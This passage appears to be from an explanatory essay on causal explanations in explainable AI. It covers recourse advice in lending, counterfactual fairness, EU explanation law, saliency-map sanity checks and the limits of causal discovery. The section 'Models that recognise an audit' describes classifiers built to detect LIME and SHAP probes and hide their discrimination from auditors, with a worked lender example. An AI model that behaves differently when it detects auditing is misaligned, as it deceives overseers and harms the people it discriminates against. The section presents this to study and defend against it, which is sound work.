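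These figures show how far the two kinds of advice can differ, but not whether either works, because no customer acted on the advice. Karimi and colleagues had already proved that their method can't recommend a costlier action than the explanation does, if both actions are available. They estimated the causal equations by linear regression and defined an action's cost as the size of the change relative to the feature's range.

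Advice must also specify the kind of action. Suppose the first applicant, whose savings rise with her income, gets a pay rise of 3 and a gift of 2. If she keeps saving as usual, her savings reach 25 + 1.5 + 2 = 28.5, and her score is 43 + 57 = 100. Advice that treats the gift as fixing her savings at 27 predicts a score of 97 and wrongly implies that this plan will fail. Other actions change several features at once. A new job, for example, may raise someone's income but reset the length of her employment. Some features, such as a credit score, can be changed only by changing other features.

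The method's main weakness is that it needs the true causal model, which a lender rarely has. If family wealth raises both income and savings, for example, the slope of 0.5 in the lender's records may overstate the effect of a pay rise. With a true slope of 0.2, a rise of 5 would add only 1 to the applicant's savings, and her score would reach 97. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that researchers later proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, but also developed advice that succeeds with high probability when only the causal graph is known.

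Karimi and colleagues reply that advice without a causal model also relies on causal assumptions. It assumes either that the features don't affect one another or that people can hold them fixed without effort. This is fair, since ignoring the link between income and savings amounts to assuming a slope of zero. But it doesn't make the lender's estimate of the slope more accurate.

### Advice with its conditions attached

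Even correct causal advice can mislead someone who doesn't know its conditions. If the first applicant learns that a pay rise of 5 is enough, she may decide to spend the extra money. Her savings then stay at 25, her score reaches only 95, and the lender refuses her again.

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) includes such conditions in its definition of an explanation. A counterfactual explanation specifies the change, the features that must keep their actual values, and the features that people must leave alone. For this applicant, it would be: "You were refused because your income was 40 rather than 45, provided that the other influences on your savings stay the same and you let your savings grow with your income." Leaving savings alone differs from holding them fixed, because to keep them at 25 after a pay rise she would have to spend the extra money.

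A person who hasn't applied yet may want to know what would guarantee approval. Beckers calls the answer a sufficient explanation, and it must also list the features to leave alone. For example, savings of 50 are enough at any income, but an income of 45 is enough for someone with *u* = 5 only if she leaves her savings alone.

A pattern in the lender's records can't replace such an explanation. In Beckers's example, customers with very large savings rent a safety deposit box, so every applicant with a box gets a loan, but renting a box wouldn't help anyone else get approved.

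Beckers also defines actual causes, which can explain an outcome that no single change would have reversed. Suppose another applicant has an income of 120 and *u* = 60, so her savings are also 120. She would have qualified even with no income, because her savings would still have been 60. But her income of 120 is also enough by itself, while an income of 90 would not be. So under Beckers's definition, her income being 120 rather than 90 is an actual cause of the approval. This matters if she plans to spend all her savings and move to a job that pays 90, because she would then no longer qualify.

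Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of a causal model without random steps, and offers definitions rather than a method that a lender could run. But he usefully shows that if no feature affects another, the different kinds of sufficient explanation all coincide, as do the different kinds of counterfactual explanation. A lender that ignores causal links therefore cannot express the warning about savings.

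### Would the decision have been the same for someone of another race?

An applicant who suspects discrimination can ask a similar counterfactual question about herself. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person and every possible output *y*,

P(*Ŷ*[*A*←*a*] = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*[*A*←*a*′] = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

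Here *A* is a protected attribute such as race, *X* is the rest of the person's record, and *Ŷ*[*A*←*a*′] is the prediction she would have received if *A* had been *a*′. We compute this prediction with the same three steps: we infer her background factors, set *A* to *a*′, and update everything that depends on *A*.

In one of their examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but don't drive more aggressively. Suppose a driver's preference for red is *X* = *A* + *U*, where *A* is 1 for members of the group and *U* measures aggressive driving. A driver with *A* = 1 and *U* = 1 has *X* = 2.

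If an insurer charges 100 + 50*X*, she pays 200. Had she belonged to the other group, *X* would have been 1 and she would have paid 150. The premium is unfair by this definition, even though the formula doesn't include race. If the insurer instead charges 100 + 50(*X* − *A*), she pays 150 in either case. This formula includes race, but it is fair because subtracting *A* removes the influence of race on *X*.

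Switching only the race entry would reverse both verdicts. The unfair premium would pass because it doesn't use that entry, and the fair one would fail because it would rise from 150 to 200. Yet *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) both describe counterfactual fairness as keeping all other attributes the same. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what doesn't depend on the protected attribute.

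In this example, the requirements "the model must not read race" and "race must not affect the premium" conflict. An insurer could meet both by finding information about aggressive driving that race doesn't influence. Kusner and colleagues prove that any prediction based only on such information is counterfactually fair.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) question whether counterfactual fairness adds much to demographic parity, which requires a model to give each group the same distribution of predictions. They argue that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with trivial changes. In their tests, two simple methods also outperformed three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on several datasets.

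Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that demographic parity concerns groups, whereas counterfactual fairness concerns individuals. Silva, a co-author of the original paper on counterfactual fairness, points out that two causal models can match on all data and all experiments but differ on which predictions are fair.

The earlier randomised trial had the same limit. It couldn't show whether the treatment had no effect or saved some patients and killed others. Similarly, if half of each group gets a positive prediction, changing each person's group might change no one's prediction or reverse everyone's.

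This refutes the claim that the two definitions are equivalent. It also creates a problem for auditors, who can check demographic parity by comparing rates but can't determine from any data or experiment which of these two possibilities is true. A verdict of counterfactual fairness may therefore depend entirely on an assumption.

### Acceptable and unacceptable routes

Counterfactual fairness can also be stricter than a requirement is meant to be. Suppose an employer hiring interpreters scores applicants by 2*L* + *P*, where *L* is their language test result and *P* is a rating of their postcode. Belonging to a certain group lowers an applicant's *L* by 1 and her *P* by 3, so her score would be 5 points higher if she belonged to another group. The employer might defend the 2 points that come through the language test, because interpreters need the language, but not the 3 that come through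 the postcode.

A path-specific effect measures influence only along chosen routes. To isolate the postcode route, we compute *P* as if she belonged to the other group and keep *L* as it is. Researchers use the same kind of calculation to separate direct and indirect effects inside a network. Beckers reports growing agreement that fairness should forbid only influence along unfair paths, but we can't determine from the causal model which paths are unfair. If the group's schools were worse because of discrimination, for example, people could reasonably object to the language route too.

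*Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements* (Chen and Storchan, 2021) describes an investigation by New York's financial regulator into claims that Apple's credit card treated spouses unequally. The regulator found no breach of the letter of fair-lending law, because differences in the spouses' credit reports fully accounted for the results. This finding shows that the unequal results came through the credit reports, but leaves open whether that was acceptable. The regulator also called for stronger laws against discrimination in lending.

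Even a path-specific test can miss discrimination. Beckers imagines an employer who hires only candidates accepted by both Billy and Cindy. Billy rejects every religious applicant, and Cindy rejects everyone else. Nobody gets the job, so changing an applicant's religion never changes the outcome, and the process counts as counterfactually fair. But a religious applicant's religion is an actual cause of her rejection, because Billy rejected her for it. Beckers therefore proposes defining fairness by actual causes, which more sensibly counts this process as unfair.

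### What would it mean to change someone's race or sex?

All these definitions assume that it makes sense to change a person's race or sex while leaving other things alone. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that causal diagrams misrepresent what sex is. A diagram typically shows sex as a trait with arrows to its effects, such as a person's occupation. On the constructivist view the paper defends, social relations and meanings make up the category itself, so some of these links are constitutive rather than causal. Similarly, having a spouse is part of what being married means, not an effect of being married.

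If this is right, the instruction "change her sex and let the effects follow" is incomplete, because it doesn't separate what to change from what should follow. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises the related difficulty that anyone applying counterfactual fairness must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge which are closest to ours.

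One reply is to change something narrower than sex itself, such as the sex entry in a record, which an auditor can switch without any theory of what sex is. Similarly, researchers who study hiring send employers matching applications that differ only in the applicant's name. These interventions are well defined, but they measure only the response to an entry or a name. They miss any earlier effect of discrimination on a person's schooling or career, and a name may also suggest social class.

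Another possible reply is that the modeller can say exactly what she counts as part of the protected attribute and what as its effects. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* agrees that researchers should openly state their assumptions about society and discrimination, but says their models must also include constitutive relations. Stating the assumptions makes a verdict easier to dispute, but two modellers who separate the attribute from its effects differently may still reach opposite verdicts from the same data.

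The objection therefore doesn't undermine tests of how a model uses its inputs. It is much more serious for full counterfactual fairness, which requires imagining a change to a person's whole life.

### What the law entitles people to know

Someone affected by a decision rarely chooses the explanation method, so what she learns depends partly on what the law requires organisations to disclose. *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining* (Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani, 2021) summarises the relevant parts of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to know about solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts such decisions and, where it allows them, provides safeguards such as the right to contest the result. An explicit right to an explanation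 appears only in Recital 71, which isn't binding.

Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, and recommended counterfactual explanations as a way to go beyond its requirements. Other scholars disagreed about the law. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that organisations also cite GDPR compliance as a reason to use counterfactual explanations.

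The Court of Justice of the EU settled part of the dispute in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that Article 15 entitles someone like her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from her data. It ruled out a complex formula as a sufficient explanation, but suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

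That suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual explanation in Wachter and colleagues' sense, and a lender can produce one by changing entries and rerunning its model. The explanation must describe the procedure the lender actually used, not just give a plausible reason why a careful lender might refuse someone. The ruling therefore favours evidence about what changes the model's output, which is causal at the model level. It doesn't prescribe a causal method or require a causal model of the applicant's circumstances.

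Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The right applies if the decision significantly affects a person in a way that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR provisions on automated decisions, Article 86 can also apply when a human makes the final decision.

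To explain the system's role fully, a lender might need to establish whether its loan officer would have decided differently without the score. Article 86 doesn't explicitly require the lender to answer this causal question about its procedure. Under the original Act, the article would apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the same category of systems, so its practical effect may also be delayed.

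Chen and Storchan, who work for the bank J.P. Morgan, note that in the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders to explain decisions that reduce a customer's access to credit. Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets customers dispute errors in their credit reports. Explanations that hold other entries fixed are well suited to this purpose.

None of these provisions explicitly requires a lender to work out what would happen if an applicant acted on its explanation. If better-paid jobs reduce people's savings, the lender could still truthfully tell her that an income of 50 would have been enough with savings of 25. She could then take a job at that salary, apply again, and be refused again with a score of 88.

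## Do causal explanations withstand scientific scrutiny better?

The lender told its applicant something true about its model, then refused her again when she acted on it. A causal claim can be correct and still fail in use. Palacio and colleagues nevertheless expect explanations based on causal theory to be "more likely to withstand scientific scrutiny", without saying what that scrutiny involves. Four questions cover most of what a scientist would ask:

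- Has anyone stated the estimand separately from the algorithm that computes it?
- Could an experiment refute the claim?
- Has anyone written down the assumptions?
- Does the claim still hold under new interventions and on new data?

Many popular methods have no independent definition of a correct explanation. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) complain in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that often "the method defines the problem it solves". Their example is LIME, whose inventors never defined which features it should highlight, so nobody can tell when it highlights the wrong ones. The causal concept effect, by contrast, is defined without reference to any algorithm. Goyal and colleagues could therefore calculate the exact effect for their coloured bars and check each estimate against it.

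Causal methods also tend to make their assumptions easier to scrutinize, because a causal diagram states them explicitly. LIME's results depend on how far from the original input it takes its samples, but Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, point out that nobody has said what aspect of the explanation this setting should control. One exception among causal methods is the Neural Causation Coefficient, whose assumptions are hidden in its artificial training data. Stating an assumption also makes it easier to challenge but no more likely to be true, as with the lender's estimate of how savings respond to income.

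### What would count as a refutation?

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that researchers who study neural networks rely too much on intuition and striking pictures, and too rarely say what result would prove them wrong. In one example, a neuron responds most strongly to images of random static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal image may produce a plain grey square, which would mislead anyone who took it as typical of the images that excite the neuron.

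They want researchers to keep their intuitions but turn them into hypotheses that could fail. For example, "The network looks at the beak" is too vague to refute, but "Painting over the beak will at least halve the chicken score" is a claim about an intervention, and an experiment could refute it in an afternoon.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the test is severe, meaning that the claim would probably have failed it had it been false. Suppose an auditor claims that swapping the background changes a classifier's label for fewer than 1% of photographs. If the true rate is 1%, a test on 50 random photographs has only about a 40% chance of finding any changed labels. With 300 photographs, the chance is 95%. But if a generative model produces the new backgrounds and still puts chickens in farmyards, even 10,000 photographs make a weak test. A causal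 question therefore doesn't guarantee a severe test, because someone still has to choose interventions that could expose the fault.

### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the network

The best-known refutation in this field, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018), concerns heatmaps. It argues that a network's weights contain what it has learned, so an explanation of the network should change when the weights do. For a linear model *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation.

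"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a network's trained weights with random ones in three ways: all at once, layer by layer until no trained weights remained, and one layer at a time while the others kept their trained weights. After each change, it compared the new heatmap with the original. A second test compared heatmaps from a normally trained network with heatmaps from one trained on shuffled labels, which had no true pattern to learn.

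Leavitt and Morcos recount that many of the methods produced nearly identical maps in both tests. The maps also often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines and has no access to the network. People find outlines meaningful, so a map that traces a chicken looks like a good explanation even if the network has learned nothing. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names two of the methods that failed, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradient values as the gradient passes back through the network.

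The finding does not apply to all heatmaps. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradient unaltered do produce different maps when the network's weights are randomised. For integrated gradients on one image network, randomising just the last layer brought the rank correlation between the old and new maps close to zero.

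*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's result depends on the images. If a photograph shows a single object, a good explanation and an edge detector may both pick out its outline, so a similar map from an untrained network is hard to interpret. The paper instead uses pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object each network was trained to name and differed from an untrained network's maps. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test, so the paper concludes that it gives no reason to prefer either method.

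Researchers still use the original test, and some read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly under random weights, and takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". This doesn't follow, because a program that converted the weights into coloured noise would also pass, as new weights would give new noise. The test strongly checks whether a map depends on the network somehow, but not whether it describes the network correctly. *SUNY* (2023), a method that is causal at the model level, looks for image regions that are necessary or sufficient for an output. Its maps for a published example changed as they should, but this is only evidence that they depend on the network.

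Replacing the weights is itself an intervention, whose outcome is the heatmap. The more obvious intervention, painting over parts of the photograph, might have missed the fault. Suppose a map only traces the outline of the chicken. Painting over everything it highlights would spoil the picture of the chicken and lower the score, so the map would seem to be right. To catch the error, the auditor would also have to paint over regions that the map left blue and find that some of them affected the score.

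### Should different methods agree?

The correct explanation of a large network is usually unknown, so *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes checking for consistency instead. A method should first be reliable by itself, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. Heatmaps that persist after a network's weights are randomized fail the second half of this condition. Several kinds of heatmap failed the first half when other researchers added the same constant to every input, because the heatmaps changed even though the researchers had arranged for the network's predictions to stay identical.

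Once each method has passed, Schuster and Boge want several methods with the same goal to agree on the explanation. Agreement between methods that are prone to different errors is some evidence that the result isn't an artefact. Schuster and Boge report that LIME and SHAP rarely agreed in some studies.

It can be hard to tell whether two methods have the same goal. Two Shapley rules divided the credit for the lender's score differently, but each was correct for a different question. If the rules had agreed, at least one would have been wrong. A stated estimand lets an auditor tell whether two methods really conflict or address different questions, and causal notation is a good way to state one. Schuster and Boge offer definitions but no new experiments, and they accept that consistent explanations can all be mistaken.

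A dishonest provider who has to explain a decision can also exploit the disagreement between methods to offer almost any explanation, as Haufe and colleagues note. An auditor can prevent this by specifying the estimand before anyone runs a method.

### Models that recognise an audit

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, went further and built models that discriminate while appearing unbiased in both methods' explanations. One was a deliberately racist classifier for COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending. LIME and SHAP create unusual records, which a detector inside the model recognises. The model discriminates when a record looks real and behaves harmlessly when it looks artificial.

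Suppose a lender's records list income, tax paid and health, and tax is always 20% of income. The lender's program checks the tax first. If it matches the income, the program approves only healthy applicants. If it doesn't, the program ignores health and approves anyone with an income above £30,000. LIME alters the entries independently, so the tax almost never matches the income in the records it generates. It will report that income matters and health doesn't, although every real applicant's result depends on health. SHAP mixes entries from different applicants, so the program would need a more elaborate check to recognise the altered records.

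This failure doesn't fit the claim that causal methods withstand scrutiny better. LIME and SHAP do intervene on the model, and their evidence about the altered records was accurate. The mistake was extending that evidence to real records.

A more careful intervention would have exposed this lender. Suppose the auditor takes a real record and switches only the health entry. Income and tax still match, so the program treats the record as real, and the decision changes. The lender could respond by also checking health against the applicant's prescription costs. The auditor would then have to change both entries together in a believable way, which requires knowing how they are related in the world. If the program could recognise every edited record, she could only compare real applicants, and confounders could again distort the comparison, so she would do better to demand the program's code.

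A later paper, *SHLIME* (2025), proposes a defence against the attack and compares its results with Slack and colleagues' original figures, which show how often LIME or SHAP ranks each feature in its top three.

An explanation can name the wrong feature even when the model isn't deceptive. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a poor explanation suggested that a criminal justice model depended on race. The model more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data. Anyone able to run the model could have settled this by changing the race entry and keeping age fixed.

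### The weight of the box

Even a perfect experiment on the model does not rule out every misreading. Suppose a courier wants to know the weight *z* of a sealed parcel's contents. The scale shows the gross weight *x*₁ = *z* + *n*, where *n* is the weight of the empty box, and the courier's records give the box weight *x*₂ = *n*. Senders choose boxes without regard to what goes in them, so *n* and *z* are independent. The best model is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which always equals *z*.

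Take a parcel with 5 kg of contents in a 3 kg box. The gross weight is 8 kg, and the model correctly predicts 5 kg of contents. If an engineer changes the box entry to 4 kg and leaves the gross weight at 8 kg, the prediction falls to 4 kg. She can truthfully report that raising the box entry by 1 kg lowers the output by 1 kg. But a manager who reads this as a fact about parcels will wrongly conclude that heavier boxes hold lighter contents, or that a lighter box would make the contents heavier. If someone repacks the contents in a 4 kg box, the gross weight rises to 9 kg, and the model still predicts 5 kg.

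Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor variable. By itself it doesn't help predict the target, but it improves the prediction by removing unwanted variation from another feature. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who saw age ranked among the most important features could easily mistake it for a risk factor.

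They propose a criterion called the statistical association property, which a feature attribution method has if it gives nonzero attributions only to features that are statistically associated with the target. The box weight isn't associated with the target, so a method with this property must give it an attribution of zero. Earlier work by Haufe's group and others showed that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, counterfactual explanations and several other methods lack the property.

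Switching to a causal version of Shapley values doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the contents average 5 kg and the boxes 2 kg, and both follow bell curves of the same width. For the parcel above, the prediction equals the average, so the two attributions must cancel out. Each of the three rules for filling in a missing entry gives the box a share:

| Rule for the missing entry | Prediction from gross weight only | Prediction from box weight only | Credit for gross weight | Credit for box weight |
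|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | 5.5 | 5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Intervention on the model's inputs | 6 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Intervention in the world | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the last row, changing the actual box leaves the average prediction at 5. The box gets credit only when it is added second, after an intervention has already set the gross weight to 8, as if someone had leaned on the scale. A simpler estimand, the average prediction when every parcel gets a 3 kg box minus the average when every parcel gets a 2 kg one, is zero.

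Standard faithfulness checks don't catch the misreading either. Many of them remove a feature that an explanation marks as important and test whether the model gets worse. The courier's model does get worse without the box weight, so the explanation passes, as it should, because it describes the model accurately. To expose the manager's mistake, someone has to experiment on the parcels rather than the software, by putting the same contents in another box.

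Haufe and colleagues regard their property as necessary for checking models, discovering scientific facts and choosing what to change in the world, and it does seem necessary for the manager's purposes. But for a requirement such as "the model must not read the box weight", an attribution of zero would be wrong. The fair insurance premium from earlier has the same structure as the courier's model, because it includes the driver's race only to subtract its influence. Depending on the requirement, a nonzero attribution to race either proves a violation or indicates that the correction works.

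Haufe and colleagues favour an alternative called Pattern, which relates a linear model's output to each feature separately. It gives the box weight zero, because the predicted contents don't vary with the box. But it would give credit to health in the lender's original model, which scores applicants on employment alone, because healthy applicants have higher scores. So Pattern avoids a misreading about the world but can wrongly suggest that the model uses health. Haufe and colleagues say that no current method can meet every need, and that stakeholders often require information about the data as well as the model.

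### New inputs for old claims

The last of the four questions, whether a claim holds on new data, is especially demanding for claims about the inside of a network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a translation model. The English sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't give the doctor's sex, but Spanish requires a choice, and the model picks the masculine form. Suppose all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that causes the masculine form might then represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male".

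Interventions on the neuron can't distinguish between these readings, because they only confirm that it produces the masculine form. Distinguishing them requires testing what activates the neuron, using sentences for which the two readings predict different results, such as one about a male nurse. If the neuron is active for the nurse, "doctor" is the wrong label.

Lee and colleagues judge that causal and mechanistic methods "appear to better meet" Leavitt and Morcos's standard, because they more often produce hypotheses that experiments could refute. They call these hypotheses only weakly to moderately falsifiable, and base the comparison on their reading of the literature, not a count. They also list many shortcomings of these methods. Changing one internal feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change works on some inputs but not others. Several features may seem to control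 one behaviour, much as a tiny network can contain dozens of circuits that all compute its function.

Many of their examples come from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers can then strengthen a feature to steer the model. Lee and colleagues report that a feature for refusing requests, found with text in a chat format, failed to carry over to ordinary web text. In a more successful case, strengthening features related to regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text, improved a model's answers to programming tasks that needed the notation.

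They treat such inconsistency as a failure of falsifiability, which seems to be a mistake. If a researcher claims that a feature controls refusal and the feature then does nothing on web text, the experiment has refuted her claim, so the claim must have been falsifiable. A heatmap presented without a hypothesis could not have been refuted this way. Causal claims may therefore fail more often than vague ones because people know how to test them, even if causal research is better science. The Handbook's word "withstand" obscures the difference between being testable and passing the test.

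### Comparisons on the same task

It is unclear how many studies have directly compared causal and correlational methods, but four that did had mixed results. The causal estimate was clearly better in Goyal and colleagues' test on coloured bars. In the tests by Abraham and colleagues and by Toker and colleagues, matching similar texts worked better than other causal methods. In Michiels and colleagues' test on blood cells, causal attributions did better on one measure and worse on another.

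In most of these tests, the correct answer was the effect of an intervention. Methods designed to estimate such effects should do well, so the poor results of some are informative. But the results don't show whether people who use causal explanations make fewer mistakes about a requirement.

Leavitt and Morcos describe two studies that showed people heatmaps and asked them to predict a model's behaviour. The heatmaps didn't improve people's predictions in the 2017 study and helped only slightly in the 2020 one. To test whether causal explanations do better, a similar study could give one group of auditors heatmaps and another group the results of chosen interventions, ask both whether a model meets a written requirement, and count the wrong verdicts. None of the four comparisons did this.

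### Better foundations, or no explanations at all?

In 2026, several research groups argued that the field needs more than better methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues supported this argument with a survey of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was meant to achieve, and only 11% included a user study.

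A language model read the papers and answered the survey questions. The researchers checked only 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. An error rate of about 12% could greatly distort a figure as low as 11%, but the general picture is still believable because the gap between new methods and formal definitions is wide.

They also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. More than half had chosen a method because it was easy to use, while 29% cited the rigorous research behind it. About 44% didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet three-quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful. People who like such tools may have been more willing to answer.

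Moshkovitz and colleagues want each paper to define its goal, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, describe a real application and evaluate the method with its intended users. They don't call for a pause in developing methods. One objection is that deep learning made great progress before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of success, because predictions improved, while explainability has no such measure. This is a good reply, but precision alone won't provide one. They praise counterfactual explanations for their exact mathematical objective, but the applicant whose savings fell when her income rose received an explanation of this kind.

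Haufe and colleagues would begin earlier, by asking what the people involved need to know. Researchers would then turn those needs into a formal problem, design a method to solve it, analyse the method mathematically, and test it on artificial data with a known answer. The Handbook similarly advises writing the requirement as a falsifiable hypothesis before explaining anything, but Haufe and colleagues add a test that the method itself can fail. Artificial data can show that a method is wrong, as with the suppressors, but they concede that it can't cover everything that happens in real use.

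Afroogh and colleagues would largely give up explaining complex models to end users after the fact. (Haufe is one of their many co-authors, so the two papers are not fully independent.) They argue that such explanations can't be both faithful and easy to follow, because a faithful explanation needs too much detail. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI predictions, shown with explanations, lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations didn't help the clinicians notice the bias.

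The dilemma holds for explanations that try to replace the whole model with a simpler one, but it is much weaker for answers to a single question. For example, "Changing the scanner entry from fixed to portable raises this patient's score by 0.48" is both exact and easy to understand. Afroogh and colleagues accept a role for technical analysis of models, and they say that causal techniques change what counts as an explanation rather than "fix" the field. In their view, correlational attributions can suggest hypotheses, but stronger claims need evidence of causal structure and must hold in different environments.

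They want a system's outputs to be verified and certified by experts rather than explained to users. They compare this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors prescribe safely although nobody fully understands how it works. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't remove the need for causal evidence, because doctors trust the drug on the basis of clinical trials, which are interventions.

Certification also depends on choosing the right conditions to test. Experts who checked the hospital's scanner model only under the old scanning policy would have found its predicted risks accurate and missed its failure under a new one. An expert who knew the model relied on scanner type would have had a reason to test it under a different policy first.

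## When is a causal explanation impossible or unnecessary?

Rerunning the hospital's model shows whether it relies on scanner type, but past records may not show how a new scanning policy would affect patients. Some other requirements don't need a causal answer.

### One set of records, two opposite answers

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose savings are at least as large as her debts. In its records, savings and debts both average £20,000 and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of £10,000. People with more savings tend to have less debt, with a correlation of −0.8. Two causal models fit these records exactly, with amounts in thousands of pounds:

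- Savings reduce debt: debt = 36 − 0.8 × savings + *u*
- Debt prevents saving: savings = 36 − 0.8 × debt + *u*

In each model, *u* stands for outside influences. It follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 6, and it is independent of the cause.

The lender refuses an applicant with savings of 15 and debts of 24. She considers three plans:

| Plan | If savings reduce debt | If debt prevents saving |
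|---|---|---|
| Raise savings by 5 | Savings 20, debt 20: approved | Savings 20, debt 24: refused |
| Cut debt by 5 | Savings 15, debt 19: refused | Savings 19, debt 19: approved |
| Raise savings by 5 and cut debt by 4 | Savings 20, debt 20: approved | Savings 20, debt 20: approved |

*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar mortgage example, in which the plan that takes the least effort under each causal graph fails under the other. Here the safe plan takes 9 units of effort instead of 5 because nobody knows the direction of one arrow. As with the hospital's two models, more records wouldn't resolve the uncertainty.

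A hidden confounder could also explain the records. If support from relatives raises people's savings and keeps them out of debt, savings and debt may not affect each other. The first two plans would then fail, but the third would still work because it changes both amounts directly.

### What causal discovery assumes

Programs that infer causal graphs from data rely on assumptions, two common ones of which Karimi describes in the position paper that calls explainable AI "causality in disguise". Causal sufficiency means that no hidden variable is a common cause of the recorded variables. Faithfulness means that when two variables are independent in the data, their independence follows from the structure of the causal graph, not from a numerical coincidence.

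When two effects happen to cancel out, a program that infers causes from data can make serious errors. Suppose a higher income adds to people's savings directly but takes the same amount away through higher rent. Income and savings are then uncorrelated, so a program that relies on independence tests deletes the link between them. To explain the remaining link between savings and rent, it wrongly infers that savings influence rent.

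Even with both assumptions and unlimited data, these programs often find only a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same independences. The two graphs for savings and debt form such a class. If three features are all directly linked to one another, the class can contain six graphs, and with ten such features, it can contain 3,628,800. An experiment can narrow the choice. For example, the lender could give randomly chosen customers a savings bonus and see whether their debts fall.

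### What can still be reported?

Without an experiment, a researcher can sometimes report a range that must contain the answer. Suppose the hospital never recorded how ill its patients were. Half of them had portable scans, and 74% of that half had the disease. The disease rate under portable scans for everyone also depends on the other half, whose rate could have been anything from 0 to 100%:

0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.37 ≤ P(*D* = 1 | do(*S* = 1)) ≤ 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.87

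The same reasoning gives a range of 0.13 to 0.63 for fixed scans. The effect of choosing portable over fixed scans therefore lies between −0.26 and 0.74. This range includes both the true effect of zero and the rival model's effect of 0.48. It is too wide to guide the hospital, but it holds even if there are hidden confounders.

von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects*, apply bounds to advice for people whom an algorithm has refused. Their method allows hidden confounders and equations of any form. However, it works only for features with separate categories or values, and users must supply the causal graph and say where confounding may occur. If even the lower bound is on the approved side of the threshold, the advice is guaranteed to work "in expectation".

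That guarantee applies to an average score. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a plan leads to a score of 0.9 for half the people who follow it and 0.2 for the other half. The average of 0.55 is above the threshold, but the lender refuses the half who score 0.2.

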